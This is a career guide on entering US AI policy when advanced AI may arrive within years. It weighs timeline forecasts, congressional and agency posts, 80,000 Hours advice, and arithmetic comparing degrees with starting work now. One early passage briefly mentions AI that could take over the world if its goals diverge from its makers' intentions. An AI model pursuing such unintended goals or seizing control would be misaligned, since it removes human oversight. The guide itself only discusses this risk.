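# Planning a career in AI policy when advanced AI may arrive within a few years

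## Why AI timelines matter for policy careers

AI policy is the work of deciding which rules, budgets and institutions a government should apply to artificial intelligence, and then putting them into practice. In the United States, people do this work in Congress, federal agencies, the White House and research organisations outside government. The usual route to a senior post is slow, with three years of law school followed by years of junior work and promotion. But many forecasters see a substantial chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, will exist within a few years. Someone who starts law school in the autumn of 2027 will graduate in the spring of 2030, after some of the dates those forecasters give for AGI.

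The largest decisions about AI may therefore be made before such a person has any say in them. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were not the ones its makers intended. He focuses on this kind of AI because he expects it to severely disrupt any career plan that comes to fruition after it arrives.

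### The forecasts at the end of 2026

An AI "timeline" is a forecast of when AI will reach a specified level of capability. Someone has "short timelines" if they think AGI has a substantial chance of arriving within about five years. Because nobody knows the date to within a year, a good timeline spreads the probability over all the years in which AI might reach that level instead of naming a single year. The median is the year by which there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached it, and the 80% interval runs from the year when that chance is 10% to the year when it is 90%.

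Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is well known for believing in short timelines. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to past 2050. The forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. The breakdown by term is the most useful version for someone choosing between a degree and a job, because it shows how likely this AI is to arrive before a given plan produces results.

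Other forecasts differ widely, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*). He put full AGI, which could also produce new scientific theories, three to six years later.

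In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated a chance of 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved (Clark 2026, *Import AI 455*).

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 27 November 2026) is a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil puts the probability of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which AI systems find ways to use a fixed stock of computer chips more efficiently for AI research, which produces better AI systems, which find further efficiencies. Kokotajlo thinks this loop will more likely than not speed up progress a great deal. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence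 for much confidence that it would run far before it stopped.

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. The latest dates come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

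Clark and the panel disagree partly because they are forecasting different milestones. AI could take over AI research in 2028 and still need about two more decades to master every office job, which would make both forecasts about right. The milestone that matters depends on the policy. Rules on how companies may use AI to build its successor need to be in force before Clark's date, whereas a law about unemployment caused by AI could come later and still be effective.

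Forecasts also change quickly. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. By 10 November their group, the AI Futures Project, had changed its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They also expected that some time in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. That second forecast assumes no large deliberate slowdown in development, which is one of the things people in AI policy might bring about.

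Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also seems to have been too slow. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. These results are a reason to discount a median of 2050 somewhat, but they are weaker evidence about the step from fast AI research to a transformed economy, which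 nobody has a track record of predicting. Erdil's 20% before 2029 and Ord's one in five chance of transformative AI within five years both come from people who think a wait of more than a decade is more likely. A career plan therefore has to allow for both short and long timelines.

### Government posts and the time they take

In Congress, personal staff work for one senator or representative and cover whatever their office deals with, from constituents' problems to several policy areas. Committee staff specialise in their committee's subjects and do more of the writing of bills. *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, ranks committee jobs as more influential on AI and harder to get.

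Members of Congress leave much of the substance of their work to staff, who draft bills, recommend votes, help choose witnesses for hearings and write the questions. Insiders interviewed for 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* knew of several cases in which one staffer on an appropriations committee, which controls spending, had raised or cut an agency's budget by about $100 million or more. The guide is based on conversations with four people and some reading, so these anecdotes illustrate how much influence a staffer can have but don't establish what is typical.

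A graduate who joins a personal office typically starts with administrative work and helping constituents, and can often move to legislative work after one to two years. A committee post comes later, once the person has some seniority and the right contacts. Job advertisements give a rough idea of what more senior posts require. Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025) covers 1,377 advertisements for posts in personal offices over about a decade. Members looking for a chief of staff, who runs the office, wanted up to five years of relevant experience, including a senior congressional job. For a counsel, they wanted up to five years of policy experience and generally a law degree. These descriptions are based on only 15 and 14 advertisements respectively, and stated requirements don't show how long people actually take to reach these posts. Still, promotion in Congress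 is quick by government standards. Congress has no fixed career ladder, and constant turnover opens up promotions, according to University of Virginia's *Description of the Field*.

Executive branch officials are either political appointees or civil servants. Political appointees set strategy and normally leave with the administration that chose them. There is no set career path to these posts, and party affiliation matters a great deal. The White House jobs closest to AI, such as those in the Office of Science and Technology Policy, often go to people with long-standing government relationships or long experience of the subject. Civil servants carry out policy and stay when administrations change. At the Commerce Department, for instance, they administer the export controls on advanced chips. This work can be important because a rule has little effect until someone has settled its details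 and made it enforceable. 80,000 Hours warns that it usually takes a long time to rise from an entry-level job to a senior civil service post.

Some people reach senior policy roles without working their way up because they have built a reputation elsewhere, but few have a record like Paul Christiano's. He led alignment research, the effort to make AI do what people intend, at OpenAI. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body.

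Think tank researchers develop policy proposals from outside government. They can publish early in their careers and get to know officeholders, and many think tanks hire non-citizens, who are ineligible for most federal jobs. But researchers need a member of Congress to put a proposal into a bill or a regulator to write it into a rule, so their influence depends on who in government is willing to listen.

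### Career capital and policy windows

Career capital is the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make later work more effective. 80,000 Hours describes the case of Julie Chon, who spent six years in finance before moving into policy and joining the staff of the Senate Banking Committee. After the 2008 financial crisis, Senator Christopher Dodd was sponsoring a bill to improve financial regulation, and Chon's knowledge of the industry suddenly became valuable. Chon soon helped form Dodd's positions and picked two outside experts whose presentations to senators and staff strengthened the case for regulating derivatives.

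A policy window is a short period in which a policy that was politically impossible can pass. The crisis opened one for financial regulation, and by 2010 Congress had passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the largest change to the field since just after the Great Depression. Chon could use that window because Chon had already worked in finance for six years. Someone who enrolled in law school in autumn 2009, after watching the crash, would have graduated in 2012, two years after the law passed.

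Policy windows matter, but much successful legislation also has years of hearings and bargaining behind it. Tim Westmoreland, who worked for Representative Henry Waxman, organised the first congressional hearing on AIDS in 1982, and the Ryan White Act, which funded care for people with HIV, passed only in 1990. A median forecast of 2040 for advanced AI leaves time for such work in AI policy, while the AI Futures Project's dates leave hardly any. In that case, influence would go mostly to people already in place when a window opened.

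Being in place is not enough either. Congress passed major opioid laws in 2016 and 2018 that focused mainly on prescriptions, but illegally made fentanyl was driving the rise in deaths, which continued through 2022. AI changes faster than the drug trade, so a hurried AI law could also miss the main problem.

### The political calendar

Every plan also has to fit dates that applicants can't change. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026). *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) put their totals at 54 or more Senate seats and about 255 House seats. When they take over in January 2027, Democrats will chair the committees, and newly elected members will have whole offices to fill. Staff jobs in Congress are nearly always partisan, and a post with the majority generally carries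 more influence, so the change favours applicants with Democratic ties. Republicans can still build career capital in the minority.

Until January 2029, Republicans will control the executive branch and get most appointee posts. Bills from the new Congress will need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Interest groups are asking for legislation anyway. Two days after the election, Dille (2026) reported on the hopes of one such group, Chamber of Progress, in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*.

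The Congress that opens in January 2027 ends in January 2029, when the next presidential term begins. A graduate who joins a member's personal office at the start of that Congress could expect to reach legislative work between early 2028 and its final days. The law student who enrols in the autumn of 2027 misses that Congress entirely and graduates in the second year of the next presidential term. Kokotajlo's spring forecast gave a 28% chance that advanced AI would arrive before that term begins, and the group's later forecasts have shorter timelines.

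Law schools admit one class a year. Many placement fellowships, which pay a person's salary during a stint in a government office or think tank, also recruit once a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs one of the best known in AI policy. An applicant who misses a deadline early in 2027 may have to wait until 2028, when the new Congress's two-year term will be half over.

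## What 80,000 Hours advises

Much of the published advice on planning a policy career around such dates comes from 80,000 Hours, named for the number of hours in an average career. It publishes career reviews, runs a podcast and a job board, and gives free one-on-one advice. The Hoover Institution credits it with helping more than 3,000 people find careers working on the world's most pressing problems. Its staff judge careers by how much good people can do in them, and since 2016 they have ranked AI as the most pressing problem. Someone who cares mainly about pay or job security may reasonably reach different conclusions from the same facts.

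### How the advice has changed

In 2019, when the field had few jobs and consisted largely of research on new ideas, 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* encouraged people to build expertise in the subject. By 2023, when 80,000 Hours published the review *AI governance and coordination*, the field had grown to six kinds of work: government, research, industry, advocacy, auditing of AI companies, and international coordination. Some of these still had hardly any openings. The review advised people early in their careers to build career capital and wait for a good opportunity rather than aim for a particular high-impact job. Some people take a government post for its immediate impact, for example to lead an important commission, but 80,000 Hours didn't recommend planning a career around that.

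In August 2024, 80,000 Hours updated the review, by then called *AI governance and policy*, and moved this path to the top of its list, swapping it with technical research on AI safety. Its *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) gives the reasons. The number of jobs had risen sharply, governments seemed more willing to act, and AI companies were pushing back against regulation. Even if researchers found a way to make AI much safer, governments would probably still need rules to ensure that every company used it.

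80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that the whole organisation would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, because its staff thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and few laws or norms were yet in place. They admitted they were "taking a bet". One reader replied that they should have started a separate organisation for AI and kept the original one broad. The reader argued that if AGI is five years away, the world also needs experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work, whether or not those experts believe the forecast. The staff answered that their website didn't reflect the urgency they felt, and that they still cared about nuclear and biological risks where AI could make them worse. 80,000 Hours now does little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, so it is a poor source for anyone still deciding between AI policy and, say, global health.

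The most recent advice on policy careers is in two 80,000 Hours reviews, *AI policy in the US government* and *AI policy and strategy research*. The first is undated but mentions the midterms as still to come, so it was written before November 2026. In 2023 the staff emphasised a shortage of concrete proposals, but *AI policy in the US government* describes putting proposals into practice as the harder part.

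### The case for working in government

The US government has jurisdiction over the leading AI companies and key parts of the chip supply chain. Researchers outside government can propose rules for both, but 80,000 Hours argues that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than ideas. Implementation includes negotiating between agencies and drafting language that will hold up.

The review includes no measurement to support this, but bills now under discussion show why drafting matters. Some would have the government license independent organisations to evaluate AI systems. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) describes hearing of draft conditions that could exclude METR, which tests how capable AI systems are. One condition would require evaluators to be for-profit, and another would bar them from taking money from funders with ties to AI companies. This is one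 person's account of unpublished drafts. If it is right, a bill could set up outside testing but, through a few lines, exclude some of the people best able to do it.

Junior staff can affect such details because politicians and senior officials have little time to study AI and often defer to staff who know more. There may also be too few staff with this knowledge. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary, calls for the government to rebuild its expertise. But newcomers have to earn officials' trust before officials will defer to them.

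Policy windows are the other reason to be in government early, and some are much shorter than the one after the 2008 crisis. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* cites the PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance and passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress passed new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*.

People can also prepare outside government. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, began studying AI export controls in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI. They later testified to Congress on hardware controls, and their founding director became a technology adviser to the president. Their success is unusual, and 80,000 Hours passes on a warning from several experts that much AI governance research may prove useless.

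### Who is suited to it

Most federal jobs require US citizenship and a willingness to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there. According to 80,000 Hours, applicants also need to understand AI and the policy debates about it, though not at the level of a leading researcher. They need to know how bills pass and which officials matter, much of which people learn on the job. They also need to be good at building relationships, since officials make many decisions in informal conversations. 80,000 Hours says that success in Washington doesn't depend only on good ideas and results, and that people who find networking draining may do better elsewhere.

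The background check for a security clearance can take many months. Current use of illegal drugs, including marijuana even in states that have legalised it, generally disqualifies an applicant.

Research suits people who can work fairly independently, find questions they can make progress on and write clearly about them. It is also easy to try. 80,000 Hours suggests publishing a few analyses of AI policy and asking for criticism. It advises anyone who has had no encouragement after about a month to stop working alone and look for a mentor or a fellowship.

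Government work carries a high risk of burnout because of its long hours, low job security and frequent changes of colleagues and bosses. In February 2025 a federal employee with almost four years in AI policy asked whether to leave as the new administration cut back the civil service. In 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor*, the adviser replied that staying could be worth it because few officials understood AI, but not if the job made the employee miserable.

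Party politics also limits people's options, since for many jobs even a past donation can tie someone to one party. The staff of 80,000 Hours set their priorities using the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on the movement for promoting AI "doom". Readers with public ties to the movement could therefore have trouble getting hired in a Republican office.

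### The risk of doing harm

80,000 Hours considers mistakes riskier in government than in most other AI governance work, because a harmful policy is much harder to reverse than a mistaken think tank report is to correct. Most colleagues in government will also have priorities other than AI safety, so a staffer may end up working on something quite different from what they came to do.

A staffer could make AI safety look like the cause of one political camp, which would give opponents an easy reason to dismiss it. They could also help pass a weak law that leads the public to believe someone is managing the risks. The licensing scheme could have this effect if it left out the most capable evaluators. Or they could hold back technology that would have done a lot of good.

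The review recommends three precautions:

- Rule out, where possible, any course of action that might do serious damage.
- Get training, build expertise and a network, and learn from people with long experience in the field.
- Take on only projects and influence that match your abilities.

These precautions are sensible, but they slow people down. Someone who enters government after three months of preparation won't have much expertise or a wide network. They can still follow the third precaution by starting under an experienced boss and letting others choose the proposals for a while.

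### Todd's advice on timing

The government review gives no forecast of when AGI might arrive. It mentions only the threats of "a year or a decade" from now, so readers can't use it to judge whether a long career path will produce results in time. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, addresses that question in a guide to AGI careers and in an interview recorded on 7 May 2026.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview, he describes three scenarios. In the fastest, AI can do the work of an AI researcher within a couple of years, and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030. In the middle one, bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop producing large gains and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

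Todd thinks most people should plan for a date somewhat later than the fastest scenario. Some people argue for planning as if the fastest scenario were true, since the world would be least prepared for it and each person's work would count for more. Todd replies that most people can do little by 2029. He guesses that someone who has worked their way up in government for ten years might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate.

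Kokotajlo's spring forecast allows a rough check of this. It gave a 24% chance that AI better than top human experts would arrive after January 2037, by which time a graduate who starts now would have ten years' experience. If that experience multiplied the graduate's influence by ten, preparing for the later date would be worth 0.24 × 10 = 2.4, while acting earlier with a beginner's influence would be worth 0.76. Acting early would be better only if the same influence did more than about three times as much good in the faster scenarios as in the slower ones. But if the chance of a date after January 2037 were 10%, the two plans would be worth nearly the same.

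So the answer depends heavily on the forecast and on a multiplier that Todd offered as a guess. The calculation also treats the plans as mutually exclusive, but a junior government job gives someone both a little influence now and the experience that leads to more. The calculation therefore supports entering government early more than it supports preparing elsewhere.

Todd's written guide, summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, says that people under 24 should usually concentrate on career capital, and people over 30 on using the skills they already have. Those between 25 and 30 could do either. A person's opportunities matter more than these defaults. Todd also expects unusually good opportunities to continue for one to ten years after AGI arrives, so he plans over 4 to 15 years. On that view, some preparation is still worthwhile, such as a year that makes someone 30%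 more productive. He tells everyone to have a backup plan in case AGI takes much longer.

Todd suggests that people who want to change field within months start with a crash course on the main problems, proposals and organisations. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, offers one on governance that takes six days full time. The next step is to choose a broad kind of work and talk to as many people in it as possible. Todd recommends asking them what to do over the next three months to become the strongest candidate for a particular job. He then suggests applying for fellowships as well as jobs, and producing a piece of real work to show employers, such as a series of policy articles.

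Anyone who gets no offers can spend one or two years learning a useful skill in another job and then try again, or help from their current job. According to the guide, the reading and conversations take 20 to 200 hours. 80,000 Hours expects most people early in their careers to need one to three years of skill building first.

### Whether a few months is enough

Todd says that people without a background in AI can get into policy and government roles in "just a couple of months". The government review calls the path to influence long. These can both be true, because influence comes after getting the job. A lawyer or former congressional aide who learns about AI may find a policy job in a few months and bring existing contacts to it. A new graduate who gets in just as fast will still need years to become someone whom senators consult. The exception, which nobody can plan on, is a junior staffer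 whose boss takes up AI just as policy change becomes possible.

Even getting a first job that quickly is unusual. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, runs a full-time fellowship program. GovAI's job advertisement *Head of US Policy* reports nearly 20,000 applications and more than 100 participants a year, or about one place for every 200 applications. Many of those applicants may have been poorly qualified or only mildly interested, so a strong candidate's chances are better than this ratio suggests. Todd also warns that many of these jobs are very competitive. Wiblin (2026) wrote in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, a November article for 80,000 Hours, that most people can't switch to working on AI risk full time.

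Todd's evidence that people can change careers quickly is that he and his colleagues have seen many do it. He doesn't say how many people tried and failed, or how many of the successes were in government. The career he describes at most length developed more slowly. Jess Whittlestone studied philosophy, worked on evidence-based policy, moved into AI ethics and eventually became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

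The reviews draw mainly on conversations with experts, historical examples and the staff's own judgement. 80,000 Hours describes its work on the government review as a "medium-depth investigation" and thanks one outside person for comments on a draft. Neither that review nor Todd's guide tracks a group of applicants to see how many found policy jobs, how long it took and what they later achieved. The figure of 3,000 people helped doesn't make up for this, because some of them would have found similar work anyway.

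80,000 Hours also has a financial tie to the field it recommends. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), makes grants for work on AI risk and is on 80,000 Hours' list of top organisations for policy research. The staff disclose this, but it is a good reason to also seek advice from people in government who have no connection to either organisation.

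## Weighing a degree against starting work now

People entering AI policy usually consider three graduate degrees: a law degree (the Juris Doctor, or JD), a master's in public policy or international affairs, and a PhD. These take from nine months to six years. Whether that time is well spent depends on how much the degree adds to a person's influence and how much time they will have to use it.

### What a degree buys in Washington

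Think tanks and the executive branch care more about formal credentials than Congress does, according to 80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees*. A 2017 survey cited in 80,000 Hours' *Should you go to law school in the US* found that about 16% of congressional staff in Washington had a law degree and about 30% had a master's, so more than half had neither. But many people move between Congress, agencies and think tanks over a career, and eventually apply somewhere that expects a graduate degree.

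A degree can let someone start at a higher grade in the civil service. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal staff, runs from GS-1 to GS-15. A master's or law degree can qualify a newcomer for GS-9, which pays $70,623 to $91,815 in Washington in 2026, according to US Tax Tools (2026). A doctorate can qualify them for GS-11.

Experience can often take the place of a degree. The hiring rules in *Director System Operations*, a page from FERC, the federal energy regulator, require no degree for a broad group of administrative and management jobs and accept education, experience or both. Someone who starts at GS-5 or GS-7 with a bachelor's degree can usually qualify for GS-9 within a year or two, which is quicker than law school. Not having a degree is a bigger obstacle later, because senior posts often require or strongly prefer one, as 80,000 Hours notes.

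Some posts require a law degree, such as attorney-adviser jobs helping agencies implement laws and regulations. The federal government employed nearly 42,000 practising lawyers in September 2021. Legal training also helps people anticipate when a court might block a policy or when an agency lacks the authority to act, which is useful to anyone drafting an AI bill.

A law degree normally takes three years. In 2021, tuition and fees ranged from under $20,000 a year for residents at some state universities to nearly $70,000 at many highly ranked private schools. Three years at the top price would total about $210,000, before rent and food. Someone who could already get a GS-9 job would also give up about $212,000 in pay over that time. Most top law schools help graduates in lower-paid public-interest jobs repay their loans, and often forgive whatever remains after ten years, but the terms vary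 widely.

Most policy master's degrees take two years, though some take as little as nine months. The 80,000 Hours guide, which is a few years old, lists tuition of about $31,000 to $66,000 a year at the top programs. Many students pay much less, and Princeton covers tuition for everyone it admits. Much of a degree's value comes from the contacts students make. At the main Washington schools, most professors also hold policy jobs, and many classmates work in policy while they study. Some offices take only graduate students as interns. Admission is easier than at top law schools, and the leading programs accept roughly 15 to 50% of applicants.

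A US PhD often takes five or six years. Top programs commonly cover tuition and living costs, so the main drawback is the time it takes. A doctorate is necessary for most academic careers and for some senior posts in science policy and research funding. 80,000 Hours doesn't generally recommend a PhD in science or engineering as a way into policy.

### A break-even rule

Suppose someone has T years left in which their work can affect how AI develops, and has one unit of impact in each year they work. If they work throughout, their total impact is T. If they study for the first s years and the degree then multiplies their yearly impact by m, their total is m × (T − s). The degree increases their total impact if m is greater than T/(T − s).

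In 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*, Todd claims that spending a year to become 30% more productive or influential is "probably a good deal". Under the rule, with s = 1 and m = 1.3, that year breaks even when T is about 4.3, near the bottom of Todd's range of 4 to 15 years. With 4 years left, a person who studies first has 3.9 units of impact, compared with 4 for a person who starts work now. With 15 years left, the person who studies has 18.2 units, compared with 15.

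Todd's claim therefore holds across nearly the whole range, as long as the year produces a 30% gain. Todd measures that gain against whatever else the person would have done, so the 30% has to come on top of anything they would have learned in a job.

Longer degrees have to produce larger gains to break even. The table shows the factor by which a degree must multiply someone's yearly influence to do so.

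| Full-time study | 5 useful years left | 10 years left | 15 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (short master's) | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| 2 years (most policy master's) | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| 3 years (law degree) | 2.5 | 1.43 | 1.25 |
| 6 years (long PhD) | Cannot break even | 2.5 | 1.67 |

A law degree could plausibly make someone 25% more influential, especially if it gets them into posts they couldn't otherwise hold. But if advanced AI is five years away, three years of law school would leave only two years to work before it arrives. To match the influence of starting work now, the degree would have to make them 2.5 times as influential during those two years, when most graduates are still in junior jobs.

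### A worked case with an uncertain date

The rule requires a value for T, which nobody knows. It also counts every year equally, though some years may matter far more than others. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all that matters is being in a policy post when transformative AI arrives, and that someone is choosing between a placement fellowship that begins in summer 2027 and a law degree they would finish in mid-2030.

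Ord, writing for Forethought, divides Kokotajlo's spring forecast by presidential term, with 28% of the probability before January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after and 24% later. We can estimate probabilities for particular months by assuming that the chance is spread evenly within each term and that the first period starts in April 2026.

About 13% of the probability then falls before July 2027, so there is an 87% chance that the fellow is in post in time. The law graduate misses everything before January 2029 (28%) and the first 18 months of the next term (another 13%), which leaves 59%. The degree therefore has to make the graduate about 1.5 times as influential as the fellow (87 / 59 = 1.47).

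This calculation assumes that the fellowship leads to a lasting job, that the graduate finds a policy post immediately, that neither becomes more influential with experience, and that nobody can do anything useful after transformative AI arrives. The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each multiplier compares the law graduate with a fellow who has just started.

| Assumption changed | Multiplier the law degree needs |
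|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| The fellow's influence grows by half by mid-2030, then stays level | 2.1 |
| The fellow's influence doubles by mid-2030, then stays level | 2.7 |
| The law graduate has only a 50% chance of going into policy | 3.0 |
| The chance of arrival before mid-2030 is 70% instead of 41% | 2.9 |
| Ord's forecast replaces Kokotajlo's | 1.1 |
| People in post still matter for three years after arrival | 1.1 |

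The most important omission is that people also gain skill and standing on the job. Assuming that their influence grows by 50% in three years seems modest, given how quickly congressional aides can move up. The graduate then needs 2.1 times a beginner's influence, or 1.4 times that of a fellow with three years' experience, which is a lot to expect of someone just starting a first policy job.

Students also run a substantial risk of leaving policy altogether. 80,000 Hours reports anecdotally that many people who enter law school to work in policy end up practising law. Ten months after graduation, 76% of 2021 law graduates had jobs that required passing the bar exam. The rate was 87% at Harvard and 96% at Columbia. These figures overstate the loss, because some of these graduates were government lawyers who work on policy. But large debts and classmates aiming for corporate firms can change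 a student's plans.

Different forecasts can favor either choice. On Ord's forecast (10% within three years, about 20% within five), the law graduate is late in only about 16% of cases. Being late also matters much less if people in policy jobs can still do useful work for several years after advanced AI arrives, as Todd expects. Someone who shares both views has little reason to rule out law school because of timelines alone.

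The calculation also assumes the person already has a fellowship offer. An applicant who would otherwise spend three years in unrelated work gives up much less by studying. But the calculation leaves out the value of the fellow's three years of work on bills and rules before mid-2030, and laws that take effect before transformative AI arrives may matter more than anything people do afterwards.

### Arguments for speed and for patience

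People who expect AI to automate AI research within one to four years often think a long degree is unwise. They argue that ordinary career advice assumes the world will still need the same expertise when a student graduates. They also expect most of a person's influence to come in a few short crises at unpredictable times, so they recommend getting a job close to where decisions are made and staying ready to change plans. In March 2020, for example, some people who were not leading epidemiologists shaped the response to COVID-19 because they were well placed and reacted quickly.

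People who favor starting work now also point out that credentials matter less in a new field. Many questions in AI policy are so recent that nobody has studied them for more than a couple of years, and a determined newcomer can read most of what exists on a narrow topic in a few months. Some people have become leading experts on such a topic within about a year.

This is a strong argument against spending six years on a general qualification before doing any policy work, but a weaker one against a one-year master's. As with the career changers Todd describes, nobody has counted those who tried and failed. Earlier preparation also suddenly became valuable in the pandemic, since some of the people who mattered in March 2020 had spent years writing pandemic plans.

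Ord argues that people who work on AI risk are probably too reluctant to take on projects that need five or more years to pay off, such as completing a PhD, writing a book or rising through government. A book takes about five years to have much effect. Since Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at one in five, the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A person's best option is often several times better than the next one, so Ord guesses that a best option that takes five to ten years to pay off will still be the best about half the time once the person takes into account that transformative AI may arrive first.

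Ord offers his own career as evidence. In 2009 he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord worried that AGI might arrive too soon for his book *The Precipice* to matter, but he now considers the book one of the best things he has done. However, these projects can keep growing as other people join in or read the book. A law degree helps one person, so there is less chance that an enormous impact will make up for the delay. Ord accepts that AI governance is likely to be more neglected now than later, which makes immediate work more valuable. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

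His argument does affect what someone should study. By 2035 the leading companies, the main AI techniques and the politics of regulation may all be different, so detailed knowledge of today's bills could be of little use. Knowledge of administrative law will probably stay useful for longer. In Qureshi's *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice* (2026), Todd expects social skills and judgement in messy real-world situations to become more valuable as AI automates other tasks. If so, the contacts people make at a policy school may stay useful for longer than skill at legal research.

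Some career advisers argue that timelines should have little effect on whether someone does a PhD. Programs and supervisors vary widely, as does how well research suits people, so personal fit can easily outweigh any plausible change in the forecast. They add that some students publish important research in the first two years of a six-year PhD. And if a career requires a PhD, someone who skips the degree has to enter a different career, so they don't gain a head start.

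On Kokotajlo's forecast, a student who begins a six-year PhD in 2027 has only a 35% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. If nothing they do as a student matters, the PhD has to make them about 2.5 times as influential as the fellow to be worth doing. If their PhD research is half as influential as the fellow's work, they need to be only 1.7 times as influential afterwards. A gifted researcher with a good supervisor and a relevant topic could reach that, but someone with a dull topic and no wish for an academic career probably won't. Fit may well decide most cases, but shorter timelines should still lead people for whom a PhD was already a close call to decide against it.

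The 80,000 Hours guide to master's degrees similarly says that urgency counts most against a six-year PhD on an unrelated subject and is rarely the deciding factor for someone who otherwise wants a policy master's. The break-even figures support this if ten useful years are left, because a two-year master's then has to make each year of work after it only 25% more valuable. If five years are left, the required increase is 67%, and urgency should weigh much more heavily.

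### When a degree still makes sense

The case for a degree is strongest when a particular job requires it. A government litigator, for example, needs a law degree, and good articles about AI can't substitute for one. A policy master's can also be the best way into the field for someone who has spent years in an unrelated one, or who has applied widely for policy jobs without success.

In the law school guide, several contributors warn against schools outside the top 14, where tuition can be similar but careers turn out very differently. Rank matters less for jobs where the person hiring isn't a lawyer, as in some congressional offices and think tanks.

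Studying while working can avoid much of the impact lost to full-time study. Many master's programs in Washington hold evening classes so that students can keep a job. Georgetown and George Washington University offer well-regarded part-time law degrees, which typically take four years. Suppose the classes make someone a quarter less effective at work for those four years. With ten useful years left, the degree has to raise their later impact by 17% to make up for the lost work, compared with 43% for three years of full-time study. With five years left, it has to double their impact, because only one year remains after graduation.

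A few law schools offer two-year degrees, but generally not the ones with the best record of placing graduates in selective jobs. Some universities let students earn a bachelor's and a master's in five years, which saves one year.

Someone deciding between a degree and a job can apply to one or two top programs while also applying for jobs, then compare the offers. Policy schools usually set deadlines between December and February for an autumn start, and some funding deadlines are earlier. A school may let an admitted applicant defer to take a good job.

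80,000 Hours warns that many people enter law school partly to avoid deciding what to do. A likely sign is that an applicant can't name a job they want that the degree would help them get. Another is that they are leaving a promising policy job because they feel everyone should have a graduate degree. People who already have elite credentials gain less from another, and those who go straight from college may be taking the easiest next step.

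Before enrolling, applicants can look up the education of people who hold the jobs they want, and ask a few of them whether they would hire someone without the degree. Anyone considering law school can also sit in on a class and read an appeals court opinion, since law students spend much of their first year reading such opinions.

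## Getting into government or Congress quickly

Someone who decides against a degree can apply for a placement fellowship or seek a job directly with a government or congressional office. A fellowship provides training and contacts but takes most of a year to begin. Applying directly can be quicker but depends more on personal connections. 80,000 Hours considers fellowships among the best ways into policy work.

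### The Horizon Fellowship

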